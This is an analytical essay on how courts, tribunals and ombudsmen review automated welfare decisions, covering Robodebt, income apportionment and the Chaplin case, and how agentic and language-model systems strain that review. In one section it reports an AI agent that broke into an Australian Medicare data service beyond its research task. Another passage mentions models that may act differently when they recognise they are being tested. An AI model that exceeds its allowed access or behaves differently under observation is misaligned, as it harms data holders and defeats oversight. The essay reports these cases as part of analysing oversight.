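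People whom a fraud model never selects don't complain either. If an agency investigates only the people its model selects, it will find fraud only among them, and its records may seem to confirm that the model works.

Other people do not know that software affected them, or have no decision they can challenge. In Australia, a statistical formula called the Job Seeker Classification Instrument determines how much help an unemployed person gets from employment services. Carney reports that the government publishes neither the formula nor its error rates, and that a tribunal cannot review the result. If the formula wrongly assigns someone to online self-service, they may find it harder to meet the conditions for their benefit. They can appeal if they later lose a payment, but they cannot appeal the classification that contributed to the loss. In May 2026 the government announced plans to replace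 the formula.

Carney would let people challenge that classification, but not a tool that selects them for a fraud investigation. He argues that such a tool does no more harm than an investigator deciding which case to open, and that a regulator should check it for bias. His argument makes sense when people barely notice the investigation, but it is less convincing for Britain's advance payments, where the delay itself can do harm.

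### Would Australia's reforms stop another Robodebt?

Carney tests the reforms that followed the Royal Commission by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He also considers a scheme that uses machine learning or a large language model. He asks four questions:

1. **Would people discover how the software worked?** Probably not. The government rejected the Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. A privacy amendment that takes effect on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automated decisions, but not how the software works. Even the experienced barrister in the two Robodebt lawsuits did not know the details of the method.
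2. **Could they get their own decisions reviewed?** Yes, more easily than before. The tribunal can now publish anonymised reasons, so an agency cannot keep an important defeat private by declining to appeal. But claimants must still complete an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days. They also need a formal decision to challenge, which officials sometimes delayed or refused to make during Robodebt.
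3. **Would one successful appeal help everyone else?** Possibly. The tribunal's President must report systemic issues to ministers, agencies or the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. An agency then has three months to tell the Council what it has done, but no duty to correct the problem.
4. **Would the government act in time?** Carney doubts it, because ministers and officials want the savings that such schemes promise. Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated in a year.

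The President first used the new referral power in December 2024, over how the department divided earnings between benefit fortnights. The problem had caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. In March 2025 the Council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament eventually dealt with the errors through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme, and the High Court settled the legal question in 2026. Carney praises the tribunal for identifying the issue quickly, but notes that it did not detect or refer the unlawful job seeker cancellations.

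Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better than they prevent systemic harm. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, and he wants agencies to disclose their algorithms without exceptions. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions, but he found too little detail to be optimistic.

Some of his evidence for government resistance is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the British government refused to change Universal Credit after adverse findings about the timing of earnings. But it put forward new regulations within four months of losing the *Johnson* case, although it did not help people paid every four weeks.

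### Is one good claimant enough?

Someone who trusts the courts more could reply that the low appeal rate matters less than Carney thinks. If software treats everyone the same way, a court needs only one good claimant to expose a fault in it. Four women's pay records revealed a problem that might have affected 85,000 people, and two lawsuits did more to end Robodebt than hundreds of tribunal decisions. Courts can also be quick. In *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case that Carney himself mentions, Australia's High Court took only months to rule on the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits until the new school year began.

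This argument is right about faults in a rule, provided that somebody notices the fault, finds a lawyer and keeps going until the agency changes the rule or a judge decides the case. It is much weaker for unfair selection, which nobody can detect from one person's file.

A court victory against one agency may also leave other agencies' practices unchanged. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, found that officials in New York were still using the defective algorithm that claimants had challenged in Arkansas. The *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* recommended tracking companies that move faulty systems to new agencies, since a court order against one customer does not oblige the others to check their software.

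Carney's hypothetical lawful scheme is the hardest case for oversight that relies on a single claimant. Judges can sometimes reject a method as irrational or too unreliable to be fair, but if Parliament has authorised a poor method, a court may have no legal fault to correct. Australia's aged care system is already close to this, because the Rules prescribe the algorithm's result.

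## How long review took and what followed

Michigan stopped its automated fraud findings after 22 months, one of the shortest review delays in these cases. The longest delay that has ended, almost 18 years, concerned income apportionment, a method Australia's benefit agency used to spread wages across fortnights.

| Case | First affected decision | First outside warning | First official finding | End of the decisions | Payment | Review delay |
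|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | 2016 | March 2017 | November 2019 | From 2020 | 52 months |
| Job seekers: missing discretion | April 2022 | September 2023 | August 2025 | July 2024 | By December 2025 | 27 months |
| Job seekers: wrong dates | December 2020 | None known | None; the agency found it | September 2024 | Claims opened October 2026 | 45 months |
| Income apportionment | September 2003 or earlier | October 2020 | February 2021 | Mid-2021 | Claims opened January 2026 | Almost 18 years |
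| Australian aged care | November 2025 | By February 2026 | October 2026 | Continuing | None | 13 months so far |
| Dutch childcare debts | 2009 | 2013 | 2013 | October 2019 | After December 2020 | About 10 years |
| SyRI | None shown | Before launch | February 2020 | February 2020 | None | Cannot be measured |
| Michigan | October 2013 | Unclear | November 2015 | August 2015 | By August 2017 | 22 months |
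| Idaho | 2011 | 2012 | By 2015 | Replacement unfinished | None known | About 15 years so far |
| Arkansas | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 | May 2018 | 2023 settlement | About 2 years |
| Universal Credit pay dates | 2013 | By 2018 | January 2019 | Late 2020 | Individual appeals only | Over 7 years |
| Universal Credit rent | March 2024 or earlier | 2024 | January 2025 | December 2025 | Refund to the claimant | At least 21 months |
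| Phoenix | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 | Continuing | Damages agreed with unions | Over 10 years so far |
| BOSCO | By 2019 | 2019 | None | Unknown | None known | Unknown |

Some entries are judgement calls. Tribunal members rejected individual Robodebt debts from 2016, but the table uses Terry Carney's ruling of March 2017 because he held that the method itself was unlawful. The Dutch finding of 2013 came from the Rotterdam district court, and the Council of State did not take a similar view until 2019. In Idaho, a judge restricted budget cuts early in the case, so the 15 years mostly measure how slowly the state has replaced its formula. The aged care finding concerns how the department ran the system, and nobody has established how many of the results are wrong.

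The delay can come before or after someone finds the fault. Income apportionment went unchallenged for about 17 years, but the agency stopped using it within months of the first tribunal rulings, so ending it sooner required somebody to look for the fault. In Robodebt, most of the delay came after Carney's ruling, when the case needed somebody with the power to make the department stop.

### What a month of delay costs

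Robodebt produced unlawful debts for about 433,000 people in 52 months, an average of some 8,300 people a month. At that rate, about 266,000 of them received their debts in the 32 months after Carney's ruling. This is only a rough guide, because the department did not raise debts at a steady pace, but it gives a sense of how many people ordinary bureaucratic delay can affect. In 2019, the department took five months to send its request for the Solicitor-General's opinion. At the average rate, about 41,000 people would have received unlawful debts in that time.

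Michigan made about 2,000 fraud findings a month that it later reversed. The lack of discretion in the job seeker case affected about 36 people a month, but each of them lost a payment they lived on. An agency that knows how many decisions its software makes can estimate how many people a possible error affects each month as soon as a lawyer raises a doubt. The case for continuing to make those decisions while the agency waits for advice gets weaker as that number rises.

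### Durations in other disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* records how long 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems lasted, including many that involved private companies. Thirteen ended in the year they began, 14 took between one and eight years, and 16 were still going in 2026. The two longest completed disputes, over Dutch childcare benefits and Arkansas care hours, took eight and seven years. The Idaho dispute was still going after more than 14 years.

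These figures measure how long disputes lasted rather than the time review took. Arkansas had to stop using its formula about two years after introducing it, but litigation continued until a settlement in 2023. The coding is also rough. The 13 short disputes include an open letter and a hunger strike that achieved nothing, and a lawsuit over McDonald's wages described in the study as ongoing.

The study still helps explain why some results came quickly. Britain withdrew its school grading algorithm within days because the harm was obvious, the regulator was plainly responsible, and teachers' grades could replace the algorithm's. Canada had no such replacement for Phoenix.

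Change can also be slow after a win in court. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its budget tool, but in March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise the work.

### What started the reviews

Most reviews began with a person who had lost money, but an organisation usually had to fund the case or supply expertise before the case could produce a general ruling. The ACLU did this in Idaho, and Legal Aid did it in Arkansas. In the SyRI and BOSCO cases, organisations sued in their own names. Journalists prompted the Dutch privacy regulator to examine the use of nationality data. Canada's Auditor General could examine Phoenix without a complaint.

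In two Australian cases, the agency itself told the Ombudsman about the legal problem, but late. The employment department did so 14 months after outside lawyers warned it about the missing discretion. Services Australia offered a briefing on income apportionment in January 2023, 27 months after a senator asked about it publicly. The Ombudsman's office had been looking into complaints about slow debt reviews since about March 2021. Services Australia answered its inquiries without mentioning that a legal problem had caused the delays, so investigators handled the complaints one by one.

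### Limits on what ombudsmen can investigate

Australia's Ombudsman could investigate apportionment once he knew about it, while English ombudsmen generally need a complaint first. Parliament created Britain's first ombudsmen in the 1960s to investigate individual grievances, and their powers still reflect that purpose. In Australia, refusing to answer the Ombudsman's formal questions without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

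Ombudsmen may also have to turn a complaint away because a tribunal could deal with it. In July 2026 a woman complained that a council had mishandled a man's claim for housing benefit and obstructed him. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman declined to investigate in *Derbyshire Dales District Council (26 005 851)* (2026) because the refusal of benefit was under appeal. The law bars the ombudsman from investigating a matter that someone has taken to a tribunal, and the council's handling of the claim was too closely connected to the refusal.

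The rule stops two bodies from giving conflicting answers about one decision, and the tribunal can order the council to pay. But the tribunal decides only whether one man qualifies for housing benefit. If the council's software or procedures wrongly turn away many people, the ombudsman may be unable to follow up the complaint that points to the problem.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new British standards body, is considering wider powers for ombudsmen. Its *Ombudsman Review*, an update from November 2026, asks whether they should do more to investigate systemic problems before these become scandals. Ombudsmen in Northern Ireland and Wales can already open investigations on their own initiative. The commission says the evidence suggests this power has clearly helped to uncover poor treatment of vulnerable people who might never complain. It is also concerned that such investigations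 could divert money and staff from individual cases. It will publish its recommendations in February 2027.

The power would help with errors that produce no complaints, but an ombudsman also needs some way to detect them. Australia's Ombudsman has had the power for years, but in both cases above he depended on the agencies to tell him about the errors.

### How settling one case can leave the rule in place

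Settlements can keep a repeated fault out of both courts and tribunals. Once an agency has paid the claimant, a court may decide there is no dispute left to resolve. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* found that Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting a wider audit of its formula.

Accepting a settlement is sensible for someone who needs the money. Continuing the case would mean more stress and possibly legal costs, mostly to benefit strangers.

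Some legal claims can continue after the state has refunded the claimant. Nathan Roberts in Britain and Grant Bauserman in Michigan both won general rulings after getting their money back. Bauserman's claim continued because he also sought damages. Agencies find it harder to settle with an organisation that challenges a rule in its own name, because it has no individual debt to cancel.

### Income apportionment and the payslip that covered two fortnights

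Before December 2020, Australian law generally required the benefit agency, Centrelink, to count wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. Employers' pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights, and many payslips did not show which days someone had worked. In those cases, Centrelink divided the total evenly among the days the payslip covered. It had done this since at least the early 1990s, and with software tools since 2003. The law allowed this method only for people with regular hours and pay.

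Unlike Robodebt, apportionment used real payslips, typically covering a week to a month, so its errors were usually smaller. They could also go in either direction. The two examples showing this use the simplified benefit from the Robodebt example, $500 a fortnight less 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $400, and split a payslip equally between two fortnights. The wages in the first row come from an example in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023).

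| Wages actually earned | Correct benefit | Benefit after apportionment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,120, then $280 | $140 + $500 = $640 | $350 + $350 = $700 | $60 too much |
| $2,000, then nothing | $0 + $500 = $500 | $200 + $200 = $400 | $100 too little |

In the second row, the person's wages in the first fortnight were far more than enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero. Moving half of those wages into the next fortnight reduced a benefit that should have been paid in full.

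Senator Rex Patrick questioned the practice in October 2020, and in February 2021 the tribunal ordered the agency to recalculate two debts. By then Parliament had changed the rule for unrelated reasons so that wages counted when the employer paid them, which ended apportionment for new payments. In mid-2021 Services Australia stopped using apportionment to raise older debts and put thousands of debt reviews on hold.

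Anderson announced in August 2023 that apportionment had been unlawful since at least 2003. He was satisfied that, unlike in Robodebt, the agencies had honestly misunderstood the law, but they had taken too long to settle their legal position. Their lawyers still disagreed about the correct calculation. He recommended asking the Solicitor-General or having the tribunal refer the question to the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General wanted the lawyers to try to agree first, and the agencies estimated that going to court could take 24 months.

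A second report, *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), criticised the agencies for doing too little in three years to measure the effect or plan a remedy. Anderson told them to consider waiving debts on a large scale and recommended an apology. The agencies accepted all eight of his recommendations, but this did not commit them to waiving debts.

### Chaplin's debt of $911.98

Matthew Chaplin worked irregular hours at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving a student benefit. He mistakenly reported his wages after tax instead of before tax. In 2019 the agency claimed $911.98 from him. His payslips gave his hours but not the dates, and his former employer had no record of the dates either.

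The Department of Social Services now accepted that apportionment was unlawful. It proposed to count Chaplin's wages in the fortnight he received them if nobody could tell when he had earned them, which reduced his debt to $806.16. Chaplin argued that without evidence of when he had earned the money, the department could not prove a debt at all.

Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, trace how each body gave a different answer:

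1. In January 2024 a tribunal member accepted apportionment, which the department had already conceded was unlawful, and rejected the department's new method. The department appealed.
2. In August 2024 a panel of three tribunal members held that Chaplin earned his wages only at the end of each pay period. The department announced that it would keep to its own interpretation.
3. In July 2025 the Full Federal Court held that a casual worker earns wages by doing the work. By two votes to one, it allowed the department to use the date of payment where other evidence was missing.

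The majority thought Parliament could not have intended people who under-reported their income to benefit from missing records. Justice Kennett, dissenting, replied that there is only one correct answer to what a person was entitled to, which cannot change because documents disappear, and that the department should not claim a debt it could not prove.

On 17 June 2026 the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for the department in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). It held that a decision-maker who knew that wages had been received but could not establish when they were earned had to count them in the fortnight of receipt. The court did not uphold apportionment. Nearly seven years of reviews and appeals had reduced Chaplin's debt by $105.82.

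In his case, the department wanted a general ruling, so it appealed when it lost, which it had declined to do over Robodebt. The question reached the country's highest court, but by then Parliament had changed the law.

### Why the government validated the old debts

On 6 November 2025, the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal. Within three weeks, both houses of Parliament had passed a law that made past apportionment valid. The Act does not validate Robodebt's averaging, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025).

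The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* gives the government's reasons. Apportionment may have affected around 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and belonging to about 3 million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid about 97 per cent of them. Only a manual check could show whether the agency had used apportionment in a particular case.

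Services Australia checked a sample of 970 debts. It found that apportionment had affected about 63 per cent, and that correcting an affected debt typically changed it by less than $100. About two-thirds of the corrected debts fell and one-third rose. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the person would still have owed something.

The department considered two broader remedies. Recalculating every debt would have required staff to ask people, employers and banks for records that often no longer existed. Waiving every debt would have meant refunding about $4 billion, some of it to people who had been overpaid or whose debts were lower because of apportionment. The department thought this would be unfair to others who had repaid correct debts.

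It also rejected leaving matters as they were. About 160,000 debt recoveries and reviews were on hold, and some people said the uncertainty had affected loans or jobs. To estimate the cost, the department assumed that each unresolved case reduced someone's quality of life by half a per cent. At the government's standard value of $245,000 for a year of life, that came to $196 million a year. The estimate depends on that assumption, but departments seldom put any figure on the harm their delays cause.

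The government instead offered compensation for debts from September 2003 to December 2020. People with debts under $200 receive the full amount of the debt. Those with larger debts receive $200 for a debt up to $1,999, $400 for one up to $4,999, and $600 for anything above that. Applications close on 29 January 2027, with another year for people in special circumstances. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to take legal action, according to the *Australian Government* guide from the welfare group TasCOSS.

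### The critics' reply

Welfare and legal aid groups had asked the government to waive the debts, although ACOSS, the national welfare council, welcomed the payments. Rudge and O'Donovan call the payments inadequate for most debts because they reflect average errors rather than each person's loss. Before the High Court ruled, they also pointed out that the government's method of calculating those averages might itself be unlawful, an objection the court has since answered.

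The amounts look reasonable on average but are least adequate where the error was greatest. The median debt was $330, so a typical applicant would receive $200 for an error of less than $100. If the sample is representative, however, up to about 350,000 debts should not have existed at all. Someone who repaid $1,500 they never owed can receive only $200 from the scheme, the same as someone whose $1,500 debt should have been higher.

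The requirement to apply is harder to defend. According to the department's own analysis, people who have repaid their debts are probably unaware of the problem, and more than half of the affected debts belong to people who no longer receive benefits. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), a statement from Chaplin's lawyers, calls on the government to contact people directly. Out-of-date addresses would make this difficult, but the agency could at least write to those still receiving benefits or repaying debts.

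Chaplin's lawyers also want a six-year limit on pursuing social security debts, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended. Parliament abolished the previous limit in 2016. Under the High Court's ruling, the department can use the date of payment when better records have disappeared, so without a time limit, people may face claims they no longer have the documents to check.

Parliament is entitled to change the law during a court case, even one involving the government, and the validation Act was a considered response to a problem that recalculation could not realistically solve. But the Act also means that a finding of unlawfulness need not lead to a refund. The government could correct Robodebt's averaged debts individually, but the apportionment errors had gone on for so long that their number became an argument for leaving the debts in place.

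### From a corrected decision to a prosecution

| What followed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agency corrected one person's decision | Robodebt debts that the tribunal rejected before 2019; Mr D's visa |
| The agency stopped or changed the practice | Robodebt, SyRI, Michigan, Universal Credit pay dates |
| The state refunded debts generally | Robodebt, Michigan |
| The state paid damages or compensation | Robodebt, Dutch childcare, Michigan, Phoenix, Arkansas |
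| An institution apologised | The Dutch Council of State; the Dutch education minister |
| Prosecutors charged an official | None known |

Stopping a practice did not necessarily help the people it had already harmed. Britain changed its treatment of pay dates but left past claimants to appeal individually. Compensation beyond a refund usually required another lawsuit or a political decision. The largest payments, in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare cases, followed public inquiries that exposed how officials and ministers had behaved.

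Few officials faced personal consequences. Robodebt led to 16 referrals to the Australian Public Service Commission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The anti-corruption commission's two findings of corrupt conduct led to no prosecutions.

Benefit recipients, by contrast, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts were affected by apportionment. In November 2023, two people convicted in such cases were still serving custodial sentences. Many of those prosecuted may have been guilty whatever the correct amount of their debt, since the charges concerned dishonesty, not the calculation. But the size of a debt can affect whether prosecutors bring charges and how severe the sentence is. Rudge and O'Donovan note that the 2025 Act provides no way to re-examine these convictions.

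## What changes when agencies use more capable AI

Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and Britain's benefit calculator all applied fixed rules, so anyone with the right documents could repeat the calculation. Review still took years in most cases. Agencies now also use machine-learning models to sort applications, and some plan to use language models to draft rulings. AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, could eventually handle whole claims.

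### Six assumptions behind review after the fact

Review works best when six things are true:

1. Somebody made an identifiable decision.
2. The reviewer can reconstruct the reasons for it.
3. The same facts produce the same result.
4. People who suffer an error complain.
5. The state can undo the harm.
6. The harm grows slowly enough for review to catch up.

Some of these failed even with simple software. Hardly any job seekers could have known that the law now gave officials a choice, for example. More capable AI puts pressure on all six:

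| Assumption | Learned model that sorts or scores | Language model that drafts reasons | Agent that acts in many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable decision | The score steers the case, but an official signs the result | An official signs, but the model may have settled the result | There may be dozens of small choices and no single decision |
| Reasons can be reconstructed | Experts can estimate which facts mattered | The text reads like reasons but may not explain the result | Only if the agency logged every step |
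| Same facts, same result | Usually, until the agency retrains the model | Not reliably | Unlikely, because each step depends on earlier ones |
| Errors produce complaints | Seldom, because people do not know their score | Less often, if a fluent letter persuades people to give up | Seldom, if nobody sees the step that went wrong |
| Harm can be undone | A refund cannot return months spent waiting | Not if a court must accept wrong findings of fact | Not if the agent has passed private data to others |
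| Harm grows slowly | It grows with the number of cases | It grows faster if officials sign more rulings a day | It could spread within hours |

Many of these entries are predictions, because little evidence exists from real government use. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the British justice system, found that AI use was "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects on people. Judges in England and Wales already have access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

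### Canada's visa queue

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officials handle them. A separate tool called Chinook, in use since 2018, condenses application files into short summaries. Lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions.

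*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official account of the sorting model with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official account included an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian agencies must complete before they use such a system. Each answer carries a weight, and the total places the system at one of four levels. The level determines which safeguards the system needs.

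The researchers found three gaps between this account and what applicants described. The department presented the system as transparent, but applicants compared results with strangers to guess how it worked. The assessment described one procedure for everyone, but applicants' experiences depended on their position in the global migration system. The assessment also did not adequately account for the harm of waiting.

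Reddit users are not a representative sample, and applicants can seldom tell whether the model, Chinook or an officer caused a delay, so the study is better evidence that applicants are confused than that errors occurred. But people who don't understand what happened are less able to challenge it. Applicants who are still waiting may also have no decision to take to court, unlike those who have been refused. Australian law has a similar gap, and the Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, has called for an amendment to clarify which automated steps count as reviewable decisions.

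### Nevada's five-minute rulings

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service to draft rulings in unemployment appeals. A language model would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the draft or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. The department expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

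A referee who spends six hours a day on rulings could finish two under the old method, at three hours each, and 72 under the new one, at five minutes each. People waiting for money would benefit from the faster rulings. But nobody can read a long transcript in five minutes, so the referee would often have to rely on the model's summary of the testimony.

In Michigan, a human judge could correct the computer's mistakes on appeal, but Nevada plans to use AI in the appeal itself. Experts quoted by Pasquale warned that this could make mistakes permanent, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

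In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to "consider" people's objections to a development but relied on a summary of them. The Federal Court held that he had to form his own view of what the objectors had said. Pasquale wants courts to apply the same duty to officials who sign reasons that a model has written.

Proving what an official thought is difficult, but the time spent on a case can be evidence. In *Carrascalao* (2017), a minister had at most 43 minutes for two cases with more than 700 pages of material, and the Federal Court found that the minister had not properly considered them. Drafting software could record when a referee opened and signed each file, giving courts this kind of evidence for every ruling.

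Pasquale also argues that a language model only predicts the next word and cannot apply the law to facts as a human clerk would. This argument gets weaker as models improve, but he does not need it, because the official has a duty to consider the case personally, however good the draft is.

Australia's main federal tribunal has been more cautious than Nevada. Its members may not use generative AI to decide outcomes or write reasons, according to a speech by its President, Kyrou (2026).

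### One file, two answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. If a drafting model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 runs on the same file, two claimants with identical facts would get different recommendations 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

A tribunal that reran the file and got another refusal would learn little. Stewart's proposed right to test a system by changing one fact at a time could also mislead people. A refused claimant who tried again would get an approval 30 per cent of the time even if they changed nothing, so someone who was approved after changing a fact might wrongly credit that change.

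Running each version many times would solve this problem. Agencies can also reduce the randomness through the model's settings and save the original output. But they need to keep the exact version of the model as well, which may be impossible if a supplier runs it and replaces it every few months.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government data portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in Parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked a Medicare statistics service belonging to Services Australia, which also pays benefits.

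| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
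| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The incident was a security breach, not a benefits decision, so it cannot show how agents would perform in a benefit office.

The event shows how late an affected agency can learn what an AI agent has done. OpenAI had to find it among billions of runs and then report it. In the job seeker case, the Ombudsman also had to wait for the organisation responsible to come forward. If an agent had wrongly altered benefit records instead, the 83 days would have spanned almost six fortnightly payments.

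### What laboratory tests add

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a British government report based on 25 expert interviews, covers three kinds of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Tribunals and ombudsmen mostly investigate incidents, and they depend on records produced by auditing and monitoring.

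In laboratory tests, some models produce written reasoning that mentions they may be under evaluation. Such a model may behave differently in ordinary use, which would give an investigator reason to doubt both its test results and its recorded reasoning.

This evidence comes from laboratories. It does not show that any government system has treated claimants differently from test cases, and it does not apply to fixed-rule software. Agencies can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise by using real past claims in the usual format. They can then compare the model's answers with results that experienced staff have checked by hand.

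### AI for claimants and ombudsmen

AI could also make it easier to seek review. Someone who does not understand a refusal letter can ask a chatbot to explain it and draft an appeal, at little or no cost. Few people appeal now, so if more did, they could expose errors that currently go unchallenged.

AI appears to be adding to the workload of the bodies that review state decisions. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. In England and Wales, people filed 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025, according to Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 44 per cent higher than in 2025. The judge in charge of the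 court that hears these cases suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to help them file claims.

So far this is only a suspicion. Caseloads rise and fall for many reasons, and were also high in the mid-2010s. Guy and Tomlinson add that the effect is less likely to appear in judicial review than in everyday complaints, which usually cost little or nothing to make. If AI is increasing even judicial review claims, the effect on ombudsmen could be much larger.

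More appeals do not always mean better ones. In October 2026 Britain's Upper Tribunal warned that AI's ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *New Generative AI Practice Direction available* (2026) announced rules on when people must verify, explain or disclose their use of AI. Such rules are reasonable, but they should not deter people who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

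Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year and 2 per cent of those affected appeal. If chatbots raised the share to 10 per cent, the tribunal would receive 1,000 appeals instead of 200. A tribunal that could decide only 200 a year would need five years to clear them. But if all 1,000 came from five software faults, five good rulings could resolve them, provided somebody spotted the patterns and the agency applied each ruling to everyone affected by that fault.

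AI could help to spot errors that agencies repeat. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI for Administrative Justice* (2024) describes complaints and appeals as a source of data on these errors. A language model could do much of the searching that staff did by hand to find Robodebt cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's statement on AI, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman*, commits the office to looking for opportunities to use AI.

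Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks whether a benefit notice gives a legally valid reason. They tried it on 50 appeals about food assistance in California:

1. A language model turns the eligibility rules into formal logic.
2. The system extracts the agency's explanation and the facts of the case.
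3. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, tests whether the explanation and facts can fit the rules.
4. If they cannot, the system identifies the rule they conflict with.

For example, a notice might refuse a family because its income of $2,400 a month is too high, when the limit for a family of that size is $2,900. The solver would find the contradiction and point to the income rule. This would not prove that the family qualified, because the agency might have had another ground for refusal. The result also depends on whether the language model translated the law correctly. A checker built on Robodebt's internal guidance would have approved the averaged debts.

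The researchers had to reconstruct the notices from appeal decisions, so they saw only cases that people had contested. An ombudsman with access to an agency's full files could check every notice, including those that nobody appealed.

### Can existing law adapt?

Michelle Gordon, a judge of Australia's High Court, believes the ordinary principles of administrative law matter more under pressure. In *Opening Remarks*, Gordon (2026) says any use of AI must have lawful authority, follow fair procedure, be transparent, come with intelligible reasons and be open to review.

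These requirements do not depend on the technology. A court can ask who had the power to decide, and whether they considered the claimant's case, without understanding how a model works. The SyRI court ruled against the Dutch government without seeing the risk models. If courts take that approach, using a system it cannot explain puts the agency at a disadvantage. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that Australian Acts also typically name somebody who is responsible for a computer's decision.

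But a court can adapt the law only when somebody brings a case, and the results are hard to predict. According to a post on the American law blog Notice & Comment, British agencies are deploying automated systems quickly although nobody can confidently predict how courts will apply established law to them, and one adverse ruling could disrupt much of government. Judges may therefore become more reluctant to make such a ruling as agencies come to depend on the software. In *Pantellerisco*, general concerns about the reliability of the benefit system were enough to defeat a claimant who was losing thousands of pounds a year.

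### Testing and approval before use

Supporters of approval before use can point to harms that no court can repair, such as a patient dying before care arrives. They can also point to Robodebt, which an independent body could have refused to approve based on little more than the department's own 2014 analysis, which showed how inaccurate averaging was. Officials said nobody had trialled the final algorithm of the Australian aged care tool before it went into use.

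Testing before use would not have caught every error. Both agencies in the job seeker case misread the amended Act, so software that cancelled payments automatically would have passed their tests. An approval also covers only the version tested, and learned models change when agencies retrain them. Canada's impact assessment takes place before use, but the agency fills in the form itself. An approval system would need independent testers, lawyers who read the Act for themselves, and a new review after each major change.

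### A standing auditor

An auditor with continuous access to an agency's systems could investigate without waiting for a complaint, a lawsuit or an admission from the agency. It could compare how a model treats different groups, notice when an update changes the results, and estimate how many people an error harms each month. Canada's Auditor General showed the value of seeing everyone's records by measuring pay errors across the whole federal workforce.

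But that audit did not make Phoenix pay people correctly. An auditor who can only report may spend years documenting the same fault. Permanent access to benefit records also creates a privacy risk, and an auditor who works alongside an agency for years may become too sympathetic to it.

Of the three approaches, a standing auditor would have helped most in the cases with the longest delays, because in those cases either nobody was looking for the fault or nobody who knew about it could stop it. But the auditor would need the power to suspend a type of decision for a short period, and the agency would need the right to challenge the suspension in court. For systems whose errors could cause someone to lose their home or their health, approval before use is also worth the delay.

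### What new laws would add

| Law or proposal | Before use | Afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government framework | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Promised in July 2026 |
| Australian private member's bill | Risk assessment | Explanations, human override for high-risk systems, Ombudsman audits | Introduced in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation and risk management for high-risk systems | Logs, human oversight, a right to an explanation | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
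| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No approval requirement | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention | Passed in June 2025 |

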